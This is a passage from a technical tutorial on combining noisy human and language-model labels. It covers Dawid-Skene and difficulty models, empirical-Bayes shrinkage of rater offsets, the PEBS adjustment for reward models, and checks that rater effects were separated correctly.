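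Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combine the two ideas for yes-or-no labels:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \lambda_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\sigma\big(\delta_i(\alpha_j^{(k)} - \beta_i)\big)$$

Each rater has one ability for true yes items and another for true no items, and $\alpha_j^{(k)}$ is the one that applies. Each item has three numbers:

- $\beta_i$ is its difficulty.
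- $\delta_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates able raters from weak ones.
- $\lambda_i$ is the chance of getting it right by guessing.

A rater with an ability of 2, labeling an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, is right 73% of the time if the guessing probability is 0 and 78% of the time if it is 0.2. Fixing difficulty and guessing at 0 and discrimination at 1 for every item reduces the model to Dawid-Skene.

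### Does the model fit the votes?

Han and colleagues tested 18 versions of the model on two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for early tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 crowd workers judged whether one sentence implied another.

To check the fit, they simulated new votes from each fitted model and compared them with the real votes, once by the number of yes votes from each rater and once by the number for each item. A very small p-value means the simulated votes do not resemble the real ones. They also measured how well each model predicted votes not used to fit it, where a score closer to zero is better.

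| Model | Dentists: item check (p) | Dentists: prediction | Crowd: item check (p) | Crowd: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | <0.001 | −8,750 | 0.002 | −5,084 |
| With difficulty | 0.218 | −8,699 | 0.006 | −5,097 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.289 | −8,697 | 0.003 | −5,103 |
| With difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.010 | −8,679 | <0.001 | −5,123 |

Dawid-Skene failed the item check on both datasets. It predicted too many items with split votes and too few items on which raters agreed, as one would expect if some items are easy and others hard.

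The evidence for the larger models is weaker than it first appears. Han and colleagues count all three as passing on the dentists' data, but only the version with difficulty alone passes both checks at the usual 5% threshold. On the crowd data, no model passes the item check, and Dawid-Skene predicts unseen votes better than the three larger models in the table.

The two criteria also conflict. On the dentists' data, a version with difficulty and discrimination but only one ability per rater had a much better prediction score, −8,193, but failed the item check. On the crowd data, a version that treated all raters as identical had the best score, −4,738, but failed both checks. Neither criterion measures how many true labels a model recovers. A poor fit is a reason to distrust the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the most likely labels are wrong.

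All these models assume one true label per item. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan, 2021) drops this assumption by sorting both items and raters into groups. Each combination of item group and rater group has its own mix of labels, so the model suits tasks where different people may give different right answers.

### Items with a single label

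Many datasets have only one label per item, and Dawid-Skene can't correct those labels. The only vote on each item is the rater's own, so the first M-step estimates an error rate of zero for every rater, and the E-step returns the original labels. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for reviews and social media posts.

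The content of the items can supply the missing comparison. Raykar and colleagues train a classifier at the same time as they estimate the raters' error rates. For yes-or-no labels, they replace the overall share of yes items with the classifier's prediction $p_i$ for each item:

$$T_i = \frac{a_i p_i}{a_i p_i + b_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of the observed labels if the true label is yes, and $b_i$ is their probability if it is no. The E-step combines the classifier's prediction with the raters' labels. The M-step updates the error rates as before and retrains the classifier on the new probabilities.

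Suppose only one rater, who is right 80% of the time, labels a comment as hateful, but the classifier gives it only a 5% chance of being hateful because it resembles many harmless comments. The classifier's estimate in effect counts as a second rater's label, and here it outweighs the first. The combined odds that the comment is hateful are (0.05/0.95) × (0.8/0.2), or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

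The retraining step uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels. If a classifier accepts only yes-or-no labels, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying each item, so that one with a 0.8 probability of yes becomes eight copies labelled yes and two labelled no. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, every method they tried for training on probabilities beat training on the most likely label. However, the simulation used the correct probabilities, and a rating model's probabilities may be overconfident.

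Neural versions add a confusion matrix for each rater on top of a network. The network predicts the true category from the item's content $x_i$, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the rater's label:

$$P(y_{ij}=l \mid x_i) = \sum_k P(z_i=k \mid x_i)\,\theta_{jkl}$$

where $z_i$ is the true category. Training adjusts the network and the matrices together to match the labels that raters gave.

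Hagerer and colleagues tested a network of this kind on sentences about organic food. Ten people each labelled separate batches of about 1,000 sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Adding rater matrices raised the classifier's accuracy from 45.8% to 50.5% with their modified training method, and to 47.8% with the usual one. On hotel reviews, where labels were more reliable, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.7%.

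Those figures don't show that the method recovered better true labels. Each test sentence in the organic food data had only one person's label, which could be wrong. Three ways of estimating the true labels, including a network that ignored who had labelled what, gave almost identical results, with kappas of at least 0.98.

A classifier is also a poor substitute for a second rater if it was trained on labels containing the same mistakes. Suppose most raters miss a coded insult. The classifier will learn that comments containing it are harmless, and the model may then count the correct labels from a rater who recognises it as errors.

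How items are assigned to raters also matters. If one person labels every sentence about pesticides, the classifier has no one else's labels for similar sentences, so it cannot distinguish a harsh rater from negative sentences. Assigning items randomly and giving some of them to several raters reduces this problem, as it does with scores. CROWDLAB, a method for finding label errors, also combines a classifier with raters' labels.

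### Comparisons with majority vote

The gains over majority vote are often small. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on crowd labels with ten raters per item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested Dawid-Skene on labels from nine language models. The models labeled three sets of inference questions that had each been answered by 100 people, and RewardBench, a set of paired answers with known preferences. The table gives the share of correct labels.

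| Data | Raters | Majority vote | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | People | 90% | 93% (MACE) |
| Order of events | People | 93% | 94% (MACE) |
| Word meanings | People | 99% | 99% (MACE) |
| MNLI | Language models | 72.0% | 70.7% (Dawid-Skene) |
| SNLI | Language models | 77.7% | 77.6% (Dawid-Skene) |
| AlphaNLI | Language models | 88.7% | 89.5% (Dawid-Skene) |
| RewardBench | Language models | 92.7% | 92.7% (Dawid-Skene) |

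The 3-point gain on sentence implication is about 24 of the 800 items, and the gain on event ordering is about five of 462. On word meanings, almost every rater was right, so there was nothing to correct. These results fit Li's finding that majority vote does well when most workers are good and each item has at least five labels.

MACE helped more in simulations with many spammers. It could recover the true labels with fewer good raters than majority vote needed, whether the spammers answered at random or always chose the same label. When Hovy and colleagues dropped the 10% of items on which MACE was least certain, accuracy rose to 95% for sentence implication and 97% for the order of events. If a dataset need not include every item, dropping uncertain ones can raise accuracy more than reweighting the votes does.

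*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models against majority vote on the same three datasets and a larger one from an online game. Models that allowed raters to differ generally did best, but those that estimated each rater separately could overfit. In the game data, half of the 294 raters had labelled 13 items or fewer, which is too few to estimate a rater's matrix for four categories. Hierarchical versions of Dawid-Skene reduce overfitting by shrinking each rater's matrix towards the average.

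### Language models as raters

Language models can label every item, so they avoid the problem of raters with few labels. But they often make the same mistakes, and Dawid-Skene treats their agreement as independent evidence. Suppose two copies of one model, each right 70% of the time, label an item yes, and an independent rater who is right 80% of the time labels it no. Treating all three as independent gives a 58% chance that the true label is yes. Counting the copies as one vote gives 37%, so no becomes the more likely label.

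EM can make this worse, because copies that always agree look accurate. In the ten-item example, A and B could be the same model under two names, and EM would still rate both as perfect and C as imperfect. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which assuming independence gives the wrong label with near-certainty, even with correct error rates for every rater. The paper's alternative adds a term for each pair of raters, so that agreement between similar models can count for less. It did better than the standard methods on three tasks with six language models.

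Kohli measured the overlap by correlating the models' errors. If *n* raters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. A majority of the 100 people defined the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Using models from different companies helped little, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

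The best single model beat both majority vote and Dawid-Skene on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench, but identifying that model required the true labels, which Dawid-Skene does not need.

The number of items also matters. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined scores from five language models and measured their rank correlation with human scores, first on all the items and then on random sets of 50. The items were news summaries from SummEval, conversations from Topical-Chat and translations from WMT22.

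| Method | SummEval: all 1,600 | 50 | Topical-Chat: all 360 | 50 | WMT22: all 19,725 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| MACE | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.418 | 0.404 |
| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.419 | 0.405 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

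With 50 items, Dawid-Skene lost most of its advantage over the plain mean, and on WMT22 it did slightly worse. In a further test with 30 random groups of five models, it scored lower on average than the plain mean on all three datasets with 50 items. On a five-point scale, each rater's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and 50 items provide an average of only ten items per true category for estimating them.

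Ahn's method, AGORA, treats the scores as ordered, so on a five-point scale it needs five numbers per rater, one reliability and four thresholds. Dawid-Skene does not use the order, so it has to learn separately that confusing 4 with 5 is less of a problem than confusing 1 with 5.

People can also correct the items on which the models are least certain. Honnibal (2026), in *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, describes a system from the software company Explosion that marks names and technologies in text. It uses a Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene to combine answers from people, three to five open-weight language models, and rules written by an AI coding assistant. Before any human review, the combined output matched GPT-5.6 Sol's on one task and beat it on the other, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. After people spent 10 to 20 minutes on the most uncertain cases, it had 50–60%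 fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The test used two small datasets. The rules and human corrections account for some of the improvement, so the test doesn't show how much Dawid-Skene contributed. Honnibal warns that the algorithm can give mixed results without trusted labels and recommends creating some, which takes little time with good annotation software.

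## Estimating raters who have labelled only a few items

A confusion matrix for five categories has 20 free parameters, so if a rater has given only five labels, most of the matrix is guesswork. If one category makes up 10% of the items, a rater with five labels has a 59% chance of seeing no items from it. Offsets are easier to estimate because each rater has only one, but five noisy scores still leave it very uncertain.

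Raters often label only a few items, even in datasets that researchers use to study individual raters. In *QuMATL*, Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) report an average of about 42 labels per rater in LabelMe, an image dataset, and 46 in a dataset of music genres, where individual totals range from 2 to 368.

There are three ways to treat raters who have labelled only a few items. Pooling gives every rater the same offset or confusion matrix. Fitting each rater separately uses only that rater's labels. Shrinkage, or partial pooling, takes a weighted average of these two estimates.

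### The shrinkage weight

Suppose raters' true offsets average zero and have a variance of $t^2$. A rater with true offset $r$ labels $n$ items of known quality, and the noise in each label has a variance of $s^2$. The observed offset $b$ is then $r$ plus noise with a variance of $s^2/n$. The shrunk estimate is $wb$, where $w$ is a weight between 0 (ignore the rater's labels) and 1 (use nothing else). Its expected squared error is

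$$E[(wb - r)^2] = w^2\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-w)^2t^2$$

The first term is the noise that the estimate lets in, and the second is the real difference between raters that it leaves out. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $w\,s^2/n = (1-w)\,t^2$. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

Suppose a rater seems to score 1.5 points too low, with $t^2 = 0.25$ and $s^2 = 1$. If the rater has labelled two items, the weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third, so the estimated offset is −0.5. If the rater has labelled twenty, the weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or five sixths, and the estimated offset is −1.25.

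The weight also equals $n/(n + s^2/t^2)$, so shrinkage is equivalent to adding $s^2/t^2$ imaginary labels (four here) from a perfectly average rater. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated offset under each approach.

| Labels from the rater | Ignore differences | Fit each rater alone | Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
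| 20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Estimating a rater's offset from their own labels alone is less accurate than making no correction when the rater has fewer than four labels, but nearly as accurate as shrinkage with twenty labels. Shrinkage has the lowest error at any number of labels, but an estimated offset of −0.5 with a typical error of 0.41 is still weak evidence that the rater is harsh.

In real data the items' qualities are estimates too, and weak links between raters make the offsets less certain than $s^2/n$ implies. The formula still works if the offset's squared standard error replaces $s^2/n$.

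### Shrinking a rater's accuracy

The same idea applies to categories. Suppose a rater got one of three labels right. Fitted alone, the rater has an accuracy of 0.33. A Beta(8,2) prior, which is equivalent to eight imaginary correct labels and two wrong ones, changes this to

$$\frac{8 + 1}{10 + 3} = 0.69$$

Under this prior, accuracies average 0.80 across raters, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The prior has the weight of ten labels, so three labels from the rater can't move the estimate far. A rater who got 10 of 30 right would have an estimated accuracy of 0.45.

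The difference matters a lot when a model combines votes. If the labels are yes or no and the two error rates are equal, a rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.33 is worse than chance, so the model would treat each yes as evidence for no. With an estimate of 0.69, a yes multiplies the odds of yes by 2.25. A rater who got all three items right would have an estimated accuracy of 1 based on those labels alone, and would outvote any number of imperfect raters. The prior reduces that estimate to 0.85, and a yes then multiplies the odds by 5.5.

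In Dawid-Skene, the M-step adds the imaginary labels to its fractional counts. With more than two categories, a Dirichlet prior adds imaginary labels to each row of the confusion matrix. *PLACO* (2026), a method for dividing work between people and AI models, uses one value for correct labels and another for all mistakes, so it needs fewer human labels.

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, in simulations with raters who were right at least 90% of the time, the data quickly outweighed differences between priors that favoured correct labels, but priors that put too much weight on mistakes badly distorted the estimated matrices. Raters with only a few labels are more exposed to this distortion because they have too little data to outweigh the prior.

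### Estimating how much raters differ

Nobody knows $t^2$ in advance, but the data contain information about it. Observed offsets vary because raters differ and because each offset contains noise. Subtracting the second part leaves an estimate of the first:

$$\hat{t}^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (b_j - \bar{b})^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \frac{s^2}{n_j}$$

Here $J$ is the number of raters and $\bar{b}$ is their average observed offset. The noise variance $s^2$ is estimated from the variation left in the scores after fitting items and raters, combined over all raters because two scores from one person are too few for a good estimate. If every rater gave two labels and the observed offsets have a variance of 0.75, noise accounts for 0.5 and $\hat{t}^2$ is the remaining 0.25. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the data determine the prior.

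With 100 raters who have two labels each, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because the error curve is flat near the best weight. Using 0.35 instead of the true 0.25 would raise the expected squared error by only about 3%.

The subtraction can also give a negative number, particularly when there are few raters or they are nearly alike. The usual remedy is to set it to zero, but that makes every weight zero and ignores all the differences between raters. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods in economics, points to a correction that keeps the estimate above zero.

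They illustrate the method with estimates of how much each school grade in a North Carolina district raises test scores. For elementary schools, the raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121. Subtracting the noise gave 0.109 for the true effects, while the shrunk estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.097. Similarly, raw rater offsets exaggerate how much raters differ, and shrunk offsets understate it. A report on the spread of severity should therefore give $\hat{t}$ rather than the spread of the raw or shrunk offsets.

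### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the raters, the items and the variation between raters together. It assumes that each rater's offset or confusion matrix comes from a distribution for the whole pool, and it estimates that distribution's average and spread. The more alike the raters are, the narrower the fitted spread and the more the model pulls each rater's estimate toward the pool average. Each estimate also includes the uncertainty about the spread, which the simple formula leaves out.

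Paun and colleagues compared three versions of Dawid-Skene that differ in how much they pool. The prediction score measures how well a model predicts labels it wasn't fitted to, averaged per item. Values closer to zero are better.

| Test | One matrix for all raters | A separate matrix for each | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels: sentence implication | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Correct labels: online game | 87% | 94% | 89% |
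| Prediction: word meanings | −0.75 | −1.19 | −0.63 |
| Prediction: sentence implication | −5.93 | −4.98 | −4.71 |
| Prediction: order of events | −5.84 | −2.61 | −2.62 |
| Prediction: online game | −4.67 | −2.99 | −3.02 |

On the word-meaning data, using a separate matrix for each rater gave worse predictions than using a single shared one. Almost all of those raters were accurate, so the separate matrices mostly fitted noise. The hierarchical version predicted best or nearly best on every dataset.

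The hierarchical model did less well at recovering correct labels in the game, where it was 5 percentage points behind separate matrices. A handful of skilled players had supplied most of the labels, and a large number of weaker players the rest. Paun and colleagues suggest that the model fell behind because it assumes one population spread around one average, when these players formed two groups. The prediction test for the game left out players with fewer than five labels, who were at least a quarter of all players, so it doesn't show how well any of the models handle the sparsest raters.

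Hierarchical models can shrink slopes as well as offsets. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes a version for a language model that scores answers under several rubrics. Each rubric has its own offset and slope, and the estimates for a new rubric with five anchor items also draw on data from the other rubrics. The paper's experiment used one rubric and fixed priors, so it did not test this sharing of data.

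One test of the limits of a straight-line correction used a simulated rater with a curved bias. Morandi argues that going beyond 30 to 50 anchors barely improves the line's fit. With 100 anchors, the straight-line correction was about as accurate on individual items as a flexible neural method. With 1,500, its average error on a 1–5 scale was 0.359, compared with 0.320 for the neural method.

### Pooling within groups

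If raters form distinct groups, the overall average may not match any rater's accuracy. Suppose half of a pool is right 95% of the time and the other half 55%. A model that shrinks estimates towards a single average pulls those for new raters towards 75%. A model that includes the groups instead estimates the probability that a rater belongs to each one. A rater who gets their first three labels right has an 84% chance of being in the better group and an expected accuracy of 88%. A rater who gets only one of the three right is almost certainly in the weaker group and has an expected accuracy of 56%.

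*Understanding the Essence* (Chen, Feng and Zhang, 2025) uses shared confusion matrices called prototypes. Each rater has their own mix of prototypes, and each label comes from one of them. With five categories and 38 raters, a separate matrix for each rater needs 760 free parameters in total. Two prototypes need 40, plus one per rater for the mix, for a total of 78. In one audio dataset, the first prototype was accurate and the second was close to random, and most raters mainly used the first.

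The table shows average accuracy on 11 datasets.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.9% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.5% |
| Dawid-Skene with a fixed Dirichlet prior | 69.3% |
| Communities of similar raters | 68.0% |
| Two prototypes | 74.7% |

The poor result for communities, an earlier form of group pooling, shows that grouping raters doesn't guarantee an improvement. A fixed prior doesn't guarantee one either. Adding prototypes lowered the new method's accuracy, to 72.1% with seven. The published settings are the ones that scored best on these same datasets, which makes the method look better than it is, but every alternative setting in the paper still beat the best competitor's 71.8%.

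Neural networks can also share information between raters without grouping them explicitly. Zhang and colleagues represent each rater by a learned vector, and the network processes all the vectors together, so patterns in one person's labels can inform predictions about another. Their two datasets are far from sparse, averaging more than 3,000 labels per rater. *QuMAB* (2025) tests a similar method after randomly deleting labels and attributes the method's advantage to this sharing, which discourages overfitting. Random deletion makes the test easier than real sparse data would if people who label very few items also label differently from those who label many.

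Hull and Kolesár warn that the standard shrinkage formula assumes the true effects have the same average and spread however precisely each one is measured. This may not hold in annotation, because careless people may leave early while skilled people stay. If raters with only a few labels have an average offset of −0.6, the estimate for the rater with two labels and an observed offset of −1.5 should shrink towards −0.6, not zero. The estimate is then (1/3 × −1.5) + (2/3 × −0.6) = −0.9 instead of −0.5. A simple remedy is to group raters by the precision of their estimates and calculate the average and $t^2$ separately for each group, if each group has enough people.

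### PEBS: shrinkage for reward models

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to scores that people gave to chatbot answers. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its output to each person's use of the scale:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the reward model's output into that rater's scores. The offset gives the rater's general level, and the slope how far apart they place good and bad answers.
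3. Estimate the variance of the true offsets and slopes by subtracting the noise, as above.
4. Shrink each rater's offset and slope towards the averages, with a separate weight for each.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters who had each scored at least six answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Raj split each rater's scores into five parts and used the method to predict each part from the other four.

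| Adjustment | Typical error | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Individual lines reduced the error by 7.02% without shrinkage and by 8.58% with it, so most of the reduction comes from using individual lines. The offsets contributed much more than the slopes. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and slopes alone by 0.74%.

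The simple formula predicts a reduction of about this size. A new score contains noise that no correction can remove, so the expected squared error is $s^2 + t^2$ when we ignore rater differences and $s^2 + (1-w)t^2$ when we correct for them with shrinkage. With the values in the worked example and twenty labels, correcting for rater differences reduces the typical error by 8.7% with shrinkage and 8.3% without it. Unlimited labels would reduce it by only 10.6%.

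The gain was smaller in stricter tests. PEBS reduced the error by 7.55% when predicting each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and by 5.88% when predicting scores in a conversation from the rater's other conversations. In the second test, a competing method called P-GenRM, which groups people by learned prototypes, reduced the error by 8.13%, but it requires more computation for each prediction. On PluriHarms, where people rate harm, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

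### How many ratings PEBS needs

Raj varied the number of ratings available for fitting to test how well the method works for new raters. With shrinkage, individual lines outperformed the shared line from about five ratings per rater onwards. Without shrinkage, they needed about twenty ratings per rater to match it.

For raters with about three ratings, shrinkage made predictions worse than using the shared line. The formula should never do this on average if the variances are correct, so poorly estimated variances are a likely cause. A line has two parameters, so fitting one to three points leaves very little information about the noise, and the slope is especially unstable if the three answers have similar rewards. Raj recommends using the shared line until a rater has given five ratings. A project could also start by shrinking only the offset, which requires less data.

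### Where PEBS failed

Raj also tried other base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers scored on five criteria. It does not identify its raters, so Raj treated the five criteria as raters. Raj trained the reward models to predict coherence scores, and the table shows how the adjustment changed their error.

| Base model | Change in error |
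|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20%, with a very wide confidence interval |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% |

The two reward models that failed gave similar scores to nearly all answers, which leaves little variation for fitting a slope. Raj doesn't claim to have established that this caused the failures. When the same base models learned to predict verbosity instead, the adjustment reduced the coherence error by 42–43% on all four.

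These failures involved scoring criteria rather than people. With real raters, the method reduced the error for all three base models that Raj tested on PRISM and PluriHarms, including a smaller Llama model. The failures are still a good reason to check the adjustment on held-out ratings whenever the reward model changes.

A formula for forecasting the gain from a small pilot also failed on one dataset. For an offset, the expected reduction in squared error is $wt^2$, and a similar term covers the slope. The forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets with numeric scores. On MultiPref, where people give preferences on a five-step ordinal scale, the forecast was 17.96% but the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes normally distributed rater effects and noise, which Raj considers a poor description of these answers. A model for ordered categories, such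 as a Rasch model with shrinkage, would be a better starting point.

### Demographics as a substitute

Raj found little evidence in PRISM that people with similar backgrounds use the scale alike, so a new rater's age or education would be a poor substitute for missing labels. Raj compared the fitted offsets and slopes with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets. Shrinking men's and women's offsets towards separate averages would therefore leave $t^2$ almost unchanged.

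In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reached a similar result with two datasets of offensive and hateful comments. Once their models gave each rater an individual offset, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In one dataset, hateful words affected the ratings of older raters more than those of younger raters, and in the other, the effect of age depended on political ideology.

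Their models shrink small, uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so weak demographic effects may have gone undetected. Even so, an effect that appears only on certain comments can't serve as a general offset for a new rater. Demographic information is more useful for deciding who should label particular items than for predicting how an individual uses the scale.

### Why rescaling cannot reverse a preference

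The adjustment in PEBS changes the predicted scores but not which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.7. For a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50, the predicted scores are 62 and 57. For a harsher rater with a slope of 4 and an offset of 30, they are 34.8 and 32.8. The difference is always

$$(\alpha_j x_A + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j x_B + \beta_j) = \alpha_j(x_A - x_B)$$

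where $x$ is the reward, $\alpha_j$ the slope and $\beta_j$ the offset. The offset cancels, and a positive slope can widen or narrow the gap but cannot reverse it. Only a negative slope could, and just one of the 1,394 raters had one after shrinkage. The share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% both with the shared line and with PEBS.

The size of the gap still affects how confident a prediction is. Raj found that the Bradley-Terry log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, improved by 5.7% on average, although the change for the median pair was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but the offset cancels within a pair, so unusual slopes are a more likely explanation.

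This limit applies only to two answers judged by the same rater. Even then, predicted preferences can change if researchers relabel the data with the corrected scores and train a new model, as Raj did in a separate experiment.

### Who is served worse

The shrinkage weight minimises the average error over all raters, but it makes predictions worse for some of them. In PRISM, PEBS predicted less accurately than the shared line for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%). Raj describes this as a drawback of shrinkage for rare raters with extreme habits, but the formula suggests that most of the 392 had ordinary habits.

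Compared with ignoring rater differences, an individual correction helps unusual raters most. It harms raters close to the average, who needed no correction and receive a noisy one. In the worked example with twenty labels, if a rater's true offset is within about 0.19 points of the average, the estimated offset is expected to be slightly less accurate than assuming zero. If offsets follow a normal distribution, this applies to about 30% of raters. Chance differences in the scores used for testing would increase the number of raters the correction appears to harm.

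Unusual raters do lose when the alternative is to fit each person alone. Hull and Kolesár prove exactly when this happens. In the notation used here, shrinkage increases a rater's expected squared error if the true offset is further from the average than

$$\sqrt{2t^2 + s^2/n}$$

In the worked example, shrinking an estimate based on two labels makes it more accurate only if the rater's true offset is less than 1 point. For a rater who scores 1.5 points too low, the shrunk estimate averages −0.5 and has a typical error of 1.03, compared with 0.71 for an estimate from the rater's own data alone. Ignoring rater differences would give an error of 1.5. In PRISM, shrinkage did better than individual lines for 77.3% of raters, so individual lines may have been better for up to 22.7%.

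The pull is strongest for raters who are unusual and new. With two labels, an observed offset of −1.5 moves by 1 point, while an offset of −0.3 moves by 0.2. With twenty labels, the −1.5 offset moves by only 0.25. This is a particular concern if people from a minority have contributed few labels and their low scores reflect a real difference of opinion. Raj recommends checking such raters separately when decisions depend on them.

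Pooling within a group can preserve a difference that individual shrinkage would mostly remove. Suppose 100 raters from one community gave two labels each and have an average offset of −1.5. Two labels are too few to estimate any one rater's offset well, but with the variances in the worked example, the estimate of the group's average is accurate to within about 0.09. Shrinking these raters' estimates towards the group's average would keep the difference. This requires knowing who belongs to the group, and Raj's results on demographics suggest that broad categories such as age or region will often be too crude.

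Unshrunk estimates are unfair in a different way when a project uses them to identify bad raters. With the values in the worked example and normally distributed offsets and noise, about 4% of raters with two labels would have an observed offset below −1.5, compared with 0.3% of raters with twenty. A fixed cutoff there would flag new raters about 13 times as often, mostly because of noise. Shrinkage reverses the imbalance. A new rater needs a much more extreme record to be flagged, so some harsh newcomers will be missed. When the decision affects an individual, collecting more labels is better than relying on either estimate. Ten more labels from a rater who has given two would reduce the typical error of the shrunk offset from 0.41 to 0.25.

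## Checking that the separation worked

A model produces an estimate for every rater even when those estimates mix up rater harshness with poor item quality. Five checks can find most of these mistakes. The first needs no labels, so a project can run it before collecting any. The next three use the project's own labels. The last needs trusted labels, and it is the only one that can find an error all raters share.

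### Simulating raters with known effects

An analyst can test the model on fake scores built from the project's real list of who labels what. The analyst invents a quality for each item and an offset for each rater, adds noise, and generates a score for every rating on the list. The analyst then fits the model to these scores, compares its estimates with the invented values, and repeats the process with new values.

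The real list matters because fake data in which everyone rates everything would hide a missing link between raters.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* simulates five raters scoring 30 people on 30 criteria, with three raters chosen at random for each person. One model treated raters' habits as fixed, and another let them change over time. When habits did change, the typical error in a person's estimated ability was 0.89 with the fixed model and 0.75 with the changing one. When habits were constant, the errors were 0.71 and 0.74. Leaving out a real effect therefore increased the error more than including an unnecessary one, although there were only ten datasets for each case.

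The simulation was meant to resemble a real exam for dental students, but it assigned raters to students differently. In the exam, two raters scored all 30 students and the other three scored ten each, with no students in common. Both designs have three raters per student, but they link the raters differently.

Accurate recovery of the true values from simulated data shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, but not that real raters behave as assumed. Simulating a violation, such as a rater who is harsh only on long answers, shows how much error it would cause.

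Simulation also shows the results to expect from the next three checks. The table uses the variances from the shrinkage example (0.25 for offsets and 1 for noise) and treats item quality as known.

| Expected result | 2 labels per rater | 20 labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between true and estimated offsets | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Reduction in typical error on held-out ratings | 3.4% | 8.7% |
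| Correlation between offsets from two halves of the data | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of unshrunk offsets: real data / shuffled data | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.25 |

### Predicting held-out ratings

The second check is to hide a random tenth of the ratings and predict them from the rest, once with rater terms and once without. The remaining data must include other ratings from the same raters and of the same items. If the rater terms don't improve the predictions, either the raters are much alike or they gave too few labels for a useful correction. A small improvement is normal because rater terms can't predict noise.

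Some criteria estimate this accuracy without hiding any ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* uses one of them, WAIC, to compare six models on the dental exam, and the best model let raters' habits change during the work. This is weak evidence that the habits did change, because nobody had recorded the order in which raters saw the students, and the analysis used the order of the data file instead.

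Better predictions don't guarantee better estimates of the items. If two groups of raters share no items, subtracting a point from one group's offsets and adding it to the items that group rated changes no prediction. Held-out ratings also can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, a point *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes about reward models. If all the raters favour longer answers, those answers will get higher held-out ratings too, and a model that has learned this bias will predict the ratings well.

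### Comparing two halves of the data

The third check is to divide the items randomly into two halves, fit the model to each half, and correlate the two sets of rater estimates. Each half has only half of a rater's labels, so this correlation $r$ understates the reliability of estimates from all the data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With twenty labels per rater, the expected 0.71 rises to 0.83. This equals the shrinkage weight of five sixths, because both are the share of variance in the observed offsets that comes from real differences between raters.

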